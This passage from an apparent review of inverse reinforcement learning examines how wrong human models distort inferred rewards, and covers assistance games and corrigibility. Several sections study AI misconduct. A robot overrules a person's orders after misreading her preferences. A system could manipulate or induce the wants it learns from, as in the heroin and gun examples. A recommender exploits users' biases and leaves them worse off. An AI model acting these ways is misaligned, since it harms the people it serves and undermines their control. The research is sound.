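D ≤ 2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ∗| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ∗)]

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible reward. The limit is proportional to the error in the discount rate, but it is steep. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and rates of 0.95 and 0.94, it allows a divergence of 13. A model that far off would typically give the person's actions probabilities hundreds of thousands of times too low.

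### A demonstrator built to mislead

Without log-concavity there may be no guarantee. Hong and colleagues prove that for any problem with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any record of behaviour, there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model, in every state and under every reward, but whom the observer still gets badly wrong. The observer's squared error is more than half the largest possible, even though every action in the record is the one this demonstrator was most likely to take in that state.

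In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an observer tries to learn whether they like low or high numbers. The person likes low numbers but has a fixation on one very narrow band just below 1, and picks from it a billion times more often than the observer's model predicts. Only people who like low numbers have this fixation. If the band is a trillionth wide, the person lands in it about once in 1,700 choices, and the model describes the rest of their behaviour almost perfectly. An observer who sees a single choice from the band will conclude that the person likes high numbers.

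Hong and colleagues consider the construction unlikely in practice because it puts the bias exactly on the actions that the observer happened to see. It also needs a continuum of actions. If a person can choose only cake or fruit, they can't become much more likely to choose cake without visibly changing their overall behaviour.

### Gridworlds, a moon landing and ten people

The next experiments tested more natural biases in three small gridworlds. A simulated person could settle at a nearby resting place worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth θ, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. The observer estimated θ by assuming the person was noisily rational. Some of the simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping, and others discounted the future too steeply. As either bias grew, the error in θ grew less than proportionally with the divergence, without sudden jumps.

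The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how simulated pilots flew. These pilots either misjudged the thrusters or had not finished learning to fly.

The last test used recordings of ten real people playing a version with simpler controls. The researchers trained one policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human. The policy failed to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before it had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then built human models that followed the imitation policy with probability α and a near-optimal pilot otherwise. The higher α was, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

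This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the real problem. Pooling ten people produces an average pilot and may hide individual quirks. The assumed models also improved by mixing in more of the correct one. A psychologist who adds one bias at a time can't be sure that each addition brings the model closer to the truth, although the simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that even the right bias at the wrong strength often helps. In every experiment, the observer had to find only a single number, so potential shaping and the other ambiguities that affect a full reward function could not arise.

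### Deciding when two rewards are close

Skalse and Abate begin with a stricter definition. A human model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if an observer who assumes f, while people really behave according to g, always infers a reward within ε of the true one:

if f(R̂) = g(R∗), then d(R̂, R∗) ≤ ε

This has to hold for every reward function under consideration, so a model fails if even one pair violates it. The definition also requires f to be accurate to within ε when it is the correct model, and to be able to produce every policy that g can produce.

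The conclusion depends heavily on how the distance d between reward functions is measured. Hong and colleagues use the squared difference between parameters, which Skalse and Abate reject. By that measure, a reward function that favours cake by 0.01 is almost identical to one that favours fruit by 0.01, yet the best choice is cake under the first and fruit under the second. Doubling every reward can also produce a large distance without changing which choice is best.

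To compare two rewards, the STARC distance first replaces each with its smallest version under potential shaping and redistribution over next states. This removes differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies. It then scales both to length 1 and halves the ordinary distance between them. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in reverse. At 0.5 they are roughly unrelated.

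If a machine replaces one policy with another that scores at least as high under the inferred reward, the person's loss is at most a fixed multiple of the STARC distance. This loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, some replacement of this kind does correspondingly large harm.

### Near-ties

Skalse and Abate prove that, under this definition, no continuous human model is robust to small changes in the observed policy. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward produce small changes in behaviour, which is true of both noisy rationality and maximum causal entropy. The result holds for every error threshold below 1, which is the distance between exactly opposite rewards.

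In the cake example with β = 1, a woman who prefers cake by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers fruit by 0.01 takes cake 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the model, or in the recorded choices, is enough to reverse the inferred preference. Considering only large rewards doesn't help, because adding potential shaping of any size to both reward functions can make them large while leaving the real preference at 0.01.

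This mistake is nearly harmless, since the wrong dessert lowers her reward by only 0.01. The STARC distance treats it as a complete reversal because it measures each error relative to the overall size of the reward differences. But options she chooses almost equally often can differ greatly in reward. Suppose cake is worth 0 to her, gravel −20 and poison −40. She picks gravel about twice in a billion choices and poison practically never. If the values of gravel and poison were swapped, her choices would change by only a few billionths, so even a tiny error in the human model could put poison above gravel. That does no harm while the café has cake, but it could do great harm if the cake runs out.

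### A discount rate wrong by one hundredth

The most surprising results concern the discount rate and the transition probabilities. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) showed that an error in either can change which policies the inferred reward favours. Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct values would still give similar rankings, and left this for later work. Their 2024 paper proved that this is not guaranteed. However close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, the error in the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to stay below any threshold smaller than 0.5.

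The cause is potential shaping, whose additions of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) cancel out over time only at the discount rate used to construct them. A term built with γ₁ leaves a bonus of

(γ₁ − γ₂) Φ(s′)

for each visit to s′ by someone who discounts at γ₂. Suppose Φ is 1,000 at the bakery and 0 elsewhere, and γ₁ is 0.95. Walking in adds 950 and walking out on the next step subtracts 1,000. At a rate of 0.95, the later loss counts as 950 and the visit adds nothing. At 0.94 the loss counts as only 940, so every visit is worth an extra 10.

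Suppose a woman discounts at 0.94 and the observer assumes 0.95. Under that assumption, a reward function with this swing at the bakery fits her behaviour exactly as well as one without it. If the algorithm returns the version with the swing, and an assistant plans for her at her true rate, the assistant will keep sending her to the bakery for a bonus of 10 that she doesn't feel. That bonus would easily outweigh her preference between cake and fruit. A more accurate discount rate doesn't remove the danger, because a larger Φ can offset the smaller error. If the assumed rate is 0.95, the true rate is 0.949 and Φ is 10,000, the bonus is again 10.

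Errors about the transition probabilities work in a similar way. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where someone who tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for all three moves. Another might give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Behaviour on slippery ground can't distinguish these functions. On firm ground, where anyone who tries to go right moves straight right, the first function gives 1 and the second gives −1. An observer who wrongly believes the ground is slippery could infer either one.

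False beliefs about the environment may do less damage with other kinds of feedback. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulates two people who want a robot to reach the same goal, one of whom wrongly believes that the robot can move through walls. Each person compares short stretches of behaviour, judging a stretch by its rewards plus the rewards they expect to follow from where it ends. An algorithm that modelled these expectations separately from the rewards recovered the shared reward from either person's choices. Because the algorithm had the right model of how the two people compared stretches, the result shows that an observer can separate false beliefs from goals, but it doesn't show that an observer can safely ignore those beliefs.

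These results are compatible with the limits that Hong and colleagues proved for the same two errors, although they seem to conflict. A small error in the discount rate changes the person's predicted behaviour only a little. If each policy fits only one reward, the inferred reward also changes only a little. But if many rewards fit the same policy, even a small change in the rate can make them imply different policies. Even with a correct human model, someone who learns a reward at a discount rate of 0.95 and reuses it to plan at 0.94 may collect the same false bonus, so the theorem about discounting is partly a result about ambiguity in the reward.

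### Errors that do little harm

Some errors are harmless. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that noisy rationality is robust to any error in β, and that maximum causal entropy is robust to any error in its weight α. Under noisy rationality, a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, however, and Ghosal and colleagues found that setting β too high can do serious damage when only a few choices are observed.

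A Boltzmann model with a single β also assumes that a person is equally noisy in every choice. Suppose a woman prefers cake to fruit by 1 and tea to coffee by 1, but chooses desserts carefully (β = 2) and drinks carelessly (β = 0.5). An observer who assumes β = 1 for both will infer preferences of 2 and 0.5. Both have the right sign, but the observer will conclude that dessert matters four times as much to her as the drink, and will make bad trades between them.

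Skalse and Abate also found that if the inferred reward only has to identify the best policies in the environment where the observer learned it, the assumption of noisy rationality is robust to any pattern of mistakes in which people still take the best actions most often. That covers many careless people, but not the tempted cake-eater, who takes the worse dessert nine times in ten. The assumption of perfect optimality, by contrast, is robust to no misspecification.

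### Misjudging what the person could have done

An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye, without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If one candidate reward favours the flashy packet by 2 and another favours the plain one by 2, then at β = 1 the robot treats her purchase as about 7 to 1 evidence for the first, although the purchase is not evidence for either because she considered only one packet.

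The researchers simulated such errors in four gridworlds containing lava. A simulated person chose the best route from the set available to her, and a robot interpreted her choice while assuming a different set. The table gives the average reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set, in grids where reaching the goal was worth 2. Negative numbers are gains, and "the best route" means the best one in either set.

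| | Robot assumes too few options | Robot assumes too many | Some are missing and some are extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person could take the best route | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.001 |
| She could not | cannot happen | 0.23 | 2.06 |

The first two numbers in the top row cancel because, if the person would take the same route with either set of options, swapping the two sets turns each loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues proved that a robot equally likely to make either error therefore loses nothing on average. A robot can gain from an error because imagining extra, inferior options makes it more confident in a conclusion that happens to be true.

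The worst case, in the bottom right, arises when the person's choice looks to the robot like the worst one available. Suppose she has two terrible routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot leaves out the other terrible route and wrongly assumes she had several shorter, safer ones, it concludes that she prefers long routes through lava. The loss in this category averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7, although the typical loss in every category was zero.

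Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming that the person considered a large set of options, since this makes the most harmful combination less likely. They acknowledge that they mostly drew the sets at random, which isn't how people overlook things. In a test with a more natural bias, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal and overlooked a better one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot wrongly assumed that she had considered and rejected this one route, and lost 0.67.

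### Why the verdicts differ

The optimistic and pessimistic theorems make different choices at almost every step.

| | Linear limit on the error | Negative robustness theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | Those described by a fixed list of parameters | Any reward function, or a very broad set |
| Rewards that fit the data | Exactly one, by assumption | Often a whole family |
| Distance between rewards | Difference in parameters | Difference in the ranking of policies |
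| Standard | Average over possible records of behaviour | Must hold for every reward considered |

Hong and colleagues' limit depends mainly on the assumption that there is a single best-fitting reward. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real problems, that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that nobody has shown when to expect it. Hong and colleagues concede much of this. They call the uniqueness assumption rather strong and warn that anyone who relies on the limit when log-concavity fails could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

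Defenders of the optimistic view can reply that a test is too severe if one strange reward is enough to fail it. Hardly anyone gains 950 on entering a bakery and loses 1,000 on leaving. An algorithm biased toward small or simple rewards would avoid inferring such a swing. If Φ can't exceed 10, the false bonus at discount rates of 0.95 and 0.94 is at most 0.1 per visit. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* gives another reason to limit the possible rewards.

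That 2025 paper describes problems in which every policy has infinite worst-case loss in a new environment if rewards are unbounded, even though the observer correctly assumes that the person acts optimally. Worst-case loss therefore can't be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones in these problems.

Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards could remove some of their counterexamples. For instance, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, the discount rate no longer affects which policy is best. But it is hard to be sure that the person's true reward belongs to the narrower set. Skalse and Abate also describe a probabilistic version of their standard. If the true reward probably belongs to some set, the algorithm searches within that set, and the human model is robust for rewards in it, then the inferred reward is probably close to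 the true one. Whether this helps in practice is an empirical question that depends on which rewards people have and which ones algorithms return.

Restrictions can limit the harm from a wrong human model. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with a limit on the weights, and a learner that sees demonstrations in several environments with known transitions. It proves that a slightly mistaken demonstrator adds an error proportional to the demonstrator's own shortfall under the true reward. More demonstrations don't remove this error. Assuming the wrong noise level also lowers performance here, because the performance measure includes a bonus for randomness and so depends on the reward's scale. The upper bound on this loss grows with the square of the mismatch,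 so it is four times as large for a 20% error as for a 10% error.

The restrictions require one nearby reward to explain the person's behaviour in all the environments, and the allowed difference between the true and apparent weights shrinks roughly with the square of the number of steps. For a ten-step task with the other constants set to 1, the weights may differ by only about 0.009. The temptation of 3 is far outside this margin, and no single reward could explain a woman who takes cake when she sees it and fruit when the café hides the cake.

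The negative theorems rule out a general guarantee that small errors in the human model cause only small errors in the inferred reward, but they don't show that ordinary modeling errors usually have severe effects. The positive theorems show that the error in the reward can stay proportionate to the error in the model when there are few possible rewards and the bias is small. Neither condition is safe to assume for an assistant that has to learn what someone wants from life in general.

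### An experiment that could decide

Studies with real people cover only parts of the question. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the movements of simulated robots. Policies trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ratings, although people often gave different ratings to movements with similar returns. This suggests that inconsistent ratings needn't do much harm when the aim of a task is obvious. The study provides little evidence about the effects of temptation or procrastination, which push everyone's errors in the same direction.

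*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) comes closer to the right design. Participants demonstrated tasks to a real robot arm, three times each. For each participant, the researchers fitted a reward with a maximum entropy model, using that person's demonstrations and a fixed initial set. They then used the known true reward to score the movements that the fitted reward selected. They varied how the robot asked for help but kept the human model the same. Varying the human model instead would directly measure how much a wrong one lowers the score.

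A decisive experiment would give each participant a known reward with many parts, in tasks where people tend to make systematic errors, such as work with a distant deadline. Researchers would fit a range of human models, from crude to detailed, to each person separately. Because they know the true reward, they could measure each model's error in the way the linear limit requires, which an ordinary observer can't do. They would then infer the reward without using that knowledge and let a machine act on the inferred reward in a changed environment.

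If the optimists are right, the machine's losses should shrink steadily as the human model improves, and changing the assumed discount rate from 0.95 to 0.94 should make little difference with standard algorithms. If better models often leave the losses unchanged, or small changes in the assumptions alter them sharply, then the problems in the pessimists' counterexamples also arise in ordinary behaviour. The experiment should also allow many different rewards to fit the data, because the ambiguity behind the worst results can't appear when only one number is unknown, as in the lunar landing.

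## Acting well while the human model stays unsettled

Designers might be able to build an assistant that does little harm even if they can't be sure which human model is right. Supporters of this approach think nobody has to find the true model. An assistant could use several models and act cautiously where they conflict, or let people correct it as it works. It could also stick to narrow goals or follow rules that people have written down.

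### Whether to delete a draft

Suppose a woman hasn't opened the draft of a paper for six weeks, and her assistant is clearing out her files. It considers two human models. Noisy rationality, to which it gives a probability of 0.6, implies that she has abandoned the draft. A model that allows for procrastination, with a probability of 0.4, implies that she still wants to finish it. Deleting the draft is worth 5 to her if she has abandoned it and −20 if she wants it. Keeping it is worth 0 in both cases. The assistant can also ask her, which costs 1 for the interruption. If her answer is always right, the expected values are:

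- Delete: 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5
- Keep: 0
- Ask, then do as she says: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 2

An assistant that trusted the likelier model would delete the draft and lose 5 on average. Asking is the best choice here. If p is the probability that she wants the draft, asking beats deleting when 20p is more than 1 and beats keeping when 5(1 − p) is more than 1, so the assistant should ask whenever p is between 0.05 and 0.8. Two designers with very different estimates of how common procrastination is could therefore still agree on what the assistant should do.

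The calculation changes if her answers are unreliable. She may feel so guilty about the draft that she says "delete it" and regrets it later. If someone who wants the draft gives this answer with probability r, asking is worth 2 − 8r. When r is more than 0.25, the assistant does better to keep the draft without asking. So the assistant needs a model of how people answer questions to know whether to ask.

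It may also be able to act first and let her object. Suppose it moves the draft to a bin, and the annoyance of restoring it counts as a loss of 2 for her. Acting is then worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2, slightly more than asking. But if one in ten people who want their draft would fail to notice in time and lose the full 20, the value of acting falls to 1.48 and asking is better again.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that makes this kind of calculation. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The assistant then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how much each answer would improve its next action, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if the result exceeds the value of acting immediately,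 including the value of any correction that would follow.

In simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences when it could learn from examples of other users. A system trained to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a test with ambiguous factual questions, only the assistant asked for fewer clarifications in total when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. However, language models played the users, and each had a stated intention to convey, so the tests included nobody like the guilty procrastinator.

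An assistant also has to notice that it is unsure before it can ask. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, told three vision-language models to request clarification when uncertain what a speaker was referring to. Even in this simple task, the models often failed to turn their uncertainty into suitable requests.

### Where the probabilities come from

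Observation may never improve on the 0.6 and 0.4, because six weeks of neglect can fit both models equally well. This matters less because a wide range of probabilities is acceptable, but that range depends on the assistant considering only sensible models. If it also gave every model's sign-reversed twin the same probability as the original, every plan would have an expected value of zero, since any gain under one reward function would be an equal loss under the reverse. Caution wouldn't help, because no action would be safer than any other. Someone has to assume from the start that people rarely aim for what they least want, and behaviour can't justify that assumption. Still, it is a much weaker assumption than choosing one human model and acting on it.

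Weighing one model's gains against another's losses also requires a common scale. Under noisy rationality, only the product of β and the reward can be inferred from her behaviour, so we can't tell whether deleting an abandoned draft is worth 5 or 15. At 15, deleting would be worth 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 20 = 1 and beat keeping. Asking would still be better than either, which is a good reason to ask when questions are little trouble.

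### When a robot should obey

A simpler response to doubt is to obey. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed the drawbacks of this in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In their model, a person orders an action in each round, and a robot decides whether to carry it out. A robot that infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far can do better than one that always obeys, because it can recognise an occasional mistake. They proved that the ideal robot of this kind never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational.

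The proof assumes that the robot has the right human model and knows every feature the person cares about. Suppose a robot that orders dinner knows only the prices of three restaurants, $10, $20 and $30, and the person picks the $20 one because it is the only one that can cook without nuts. Whether the robot concludes that the person prefers higher prices or lower ones, the $20 restaurant is never the best option, so the robot will never carry out this order.

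In simulations, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. They also found an advantage in a cruder method of inference, which ignores any prior and picks the preferences that make the person's orders most likely. Unlike the ideal robot, a robot using this method takes the same actions even if it is wrong about how noisy the person is.

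The cruder method also provides a test for missing features. After a single order, a robot with the right features should nearly always be able to find preferences that make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders and check how often it could find such preferences. If it failed too often, it kept obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

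The test detects only orders that no preference could explain, so it misses a wrong preference that fits the orders. The woman who is tempted by cake orders it nine times in ten, and a liking for cake explains those orders perfectly. Her robot would pass the test, conclude that she prefers cake, and start to overrule her when she orders fruit, which is what she really wants. An obedient robot would at least bring her fruit one time in ten.

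### Help from a partner who doesn't know the goal

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers now usually call an assistance game, makes correction part of the task. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. The machine does well only if the person's goal is met, so it has a reason to watch, ask and change course when the person objects. In the theory, a correction is one more action from which the machine infers the goal, not a special command, so how the machine interprets it depends on the human model.

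Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied the idea on a much larger scale than earlier work. Their assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. They needed a simulated builder to train it, so they compared eight human models with recordings of five real people. The table shows four of these models, and a lower prediction error is better.

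| Human model | Error in predicting people who built alone | Share of the house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate noisy rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planning by search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The two models that only pursued the reward built much faster than people do and predicted their actions badly. Pure imitation predicted well, but small mistakes accumulated and it fell behind. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined the two approaches. With their assistant's help, this simulated builder needed 179 actions per house instead of 245. Human participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. Participants were impressed that after they broke one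 or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed similar ones.

The experiment avoids the circularity objection because the researchers showed each builder a blueprint, so they knew the goal when they fitted the human model, as Shah and colleagues did with known rewards. For chat assistants, the researchers suggest having a language model play a person with a given task, perhaps after further training on real conversations. The language models discussed earlier predicted more rational behavior than people show, so an assistant trained with such a partner might learn to treat people's mistakes as what they wanted.

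The human model can even determine whether correction is possible. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a small tower. One possible goal needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants both at the side, but the robot gives this goal a probability of only 0.2. She places a block at the side. A robot that assumes she is simply working towards her goal reasons that this was her only good move if she wants both at the side, and one of two equally good moves otherwise. The probability of her true goal rises to

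(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had started on top, the robot would have completed the same wrong shape. Nothing she can do gets her the one she wants, however rational the robot takes her to be.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes the person it is helping picks her move partly to inform it. If she places a block at the side, the robot infers that she wants the first of two shapes, and if she places it on top, the second. She can therefore get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. But someone who wants the second shape and isn't thinking about signals may well start at the side, and the robot will then build the wrong one. The researchers argue that their robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. In this example, it does so only for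 people who know how it will interpret their moves.

A machine might also cause the behaviour it learns from. In the discussion of Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Christiano argued that this need not give the machine a motive to manipulate what people say. If it believes that people's statements always match preferences they already have, it believes that nothing it does can change those statements. Armstrong answered with a person who reports being perfectly happy because someone is pointing a gun at them. A system that assumes people are fully rational would conclude that this person likes being threatened.

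Another commenter made a similar case to Christiano's, with heroin as the example. Suppose a system assigns a 40% chance that a person likes the drug, which would make a dose worth 5, and a 60% chance that they don't, which would make it worth −5. The expected value of a dose is −1, and the system doesn't expect a dose to make the person's later answers more informative, so it doesn't give one. Armstrong answered that the reward might depend on the circumstances. A system could believe that people who have been forced to take heroin then want it, predict that a dose would create this want, and count satisfying it as a success. Such rewards are hard to rule out altogether because people do care about circumstances, as the reluctant donors in Kőszegi and Rabin's example did. A safe assistance game therefore needs a human model that discounts behaviour the machine has produced.

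### Narrower goals

Christiano and Shah have both suggested learning less about people. In *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah contrasts ambitious value learning, which seeks the standards someone would use to judge any situation, with narrow value learning, which produces the behaviour people want in a limited domain. Learning what food someone likes is much narrower than learning their life goals. Shah counts plain imitation as narrow value learning, while Christiano meant learning the goals people pursue as means to other ends. Most inverse reinforcement learning already has narrow aims.

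A narrow assistant leaves the larger questions to people, who can use its help to think them through. In the discussion of Armstrong's essay, the researcher Wei Dai doubted that this division of labour would work. He thought AI would probably speed up well-understood activities, such as scientific computing, long before it speeds up moral philosophy. Increasingly powerful systems would then serve people who don't know what they value or are wrong about it.

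Giving an assistant a narrow task limits the damage that a wrong human model can do, since an assistant that wrongly serves the woman cake won't also make larger changes to her life. But it doesn't remove the circularity, because the temptation model and noisy rationality imply opposite answers even to whether someone wants cake or fruit.

### What else a list of biases is good for

An assistant that keeps several human models in mind knows a good deal about how people go wrong. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated what a system with other aims could do with this knowledge. Each day, a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos, and it succeeds if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, that work on their irrationalities. The probability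 that the user finishes the video is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Watching it is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to the user, where 0 stands for whatever they would otherwise have done.

Suppose one video suits the user well (Δ_R² = 0.05) but has few effective tricks (Δ_p² = 0.7). The user finishes it 47% of the time, and watching it is worth 5. Another video suits the user less (Δ_R² = 0.15) but has more effective tricks (Δ_p² = 0.1). The recommender picks this second video, which the user finishes 78% of the time, even though watching it is worth −5.

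Across 150 simulated users, a recommender given both the users' preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish about 77% of its videos but gave them an average reward of about −2.4. A recommender that chose the video each user would like best had only 46% of its videos finished but gave users an average reward of about +3. Recommenders that started with partial knowledge drifted towards −2.4 as they learned the rest. During that learning, the one that started with only the preferences did the least harm, and the one that started with only the irrationalities did the most.

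Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is better for a system to learn values directly than to learn biases first and then infer values from behaviour. Armstrong's theorem with Mindermann makes this advice hard to follow, because direct learning would have to rely on evidence other than behaviour, such as what people report about themselves. The harm in the simulation came from the recommender's goal of getting videos watched. An assistant designed to serve the woman's interests could use the same knowledge to suggest a café without cake. But the risk is real for any company that builds detailed models of its users' weaknesses and profits from their attention.

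### Rules and roles in place of preferences

A designer could avoid much of this inference by writing rules for how the assistant should behave, such as never deleting a user's writing without asking. With the pay-offs above, this rule is worth 2, the same as the best plan the assistant could calculate, and the assistant can follow it without any opinion about whether the woman procrastinates. The rule wastes time when a file is obviously worthless. It also relies on the designer's assumption that people usually mind losing their work, but this is a fairly safe assumption about people in general.

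Rules still need interpretation. If the woman says "delete everything old", the assistant has to decide whether she meant the draft and whether this counts as having asked her. It would have to consider what she would probably have said if she had wanted to keep the draft, which requires a model of how what people want affects what they say. The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built uses such a model explicitly, scoring each possible intention by how well it fits what the user said.

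Some researchers would go further and stop treating preferences as the target. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as health or honesty, and often have no settled way to trade one value off against another. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may be unable to say which option is better and still not think the two are equally good. An ordinary reward function can't represent this, because under it one option is always better or the two are equal. Preferences also change over time and differ between contexts, so it is unclear what it would mean for a broadly useful assistant to satisfy them.

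Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) builds on this argument. It describes the verdicts people give in RLHF as judgements of whether an answer meets certain criteria, not as evidence of what the eventual users want. It adds that training fixes these verdicts as they were when collected, while the users and the world keep changing.

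Others reply that some inference of goals is unavoidable. Shah expects that any method that scales to human-level intelligence will have to infer preferences, if only implicitly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly concede this, saying that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help. A good assistant who found the neglected draft would wonder whether its author still wanted it. The two sides still disagree about how the assistant should use its estimate. On the preference view, it should choose whatever scores best, while on the role view it should use the estimate only within limits that the estimate can't override, such as the rule about asking first.

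The critics of preferences therefore need a human model too, and they recommend resource rationality, which explains errors as the result of sensibly using limited time and mental effort. They suggest that it may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because it restricts the kinds of error people can make. It does count against the idea that a person always does the opposite of what they want, since this would save no effort. The cake example is harder to resolve. Their approach gives more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation, which would favour the fruit the woman orders a day ahead over the cake she takes at the counter, but her choices alone can't justify that ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a different kind of reason, that an interpreter should try to make sense of people as rational while leaving room for their mistakes. They call the appeal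 of this normative, so they are defending their human model partly as a good way to treat people, as well as a description of how people behave.
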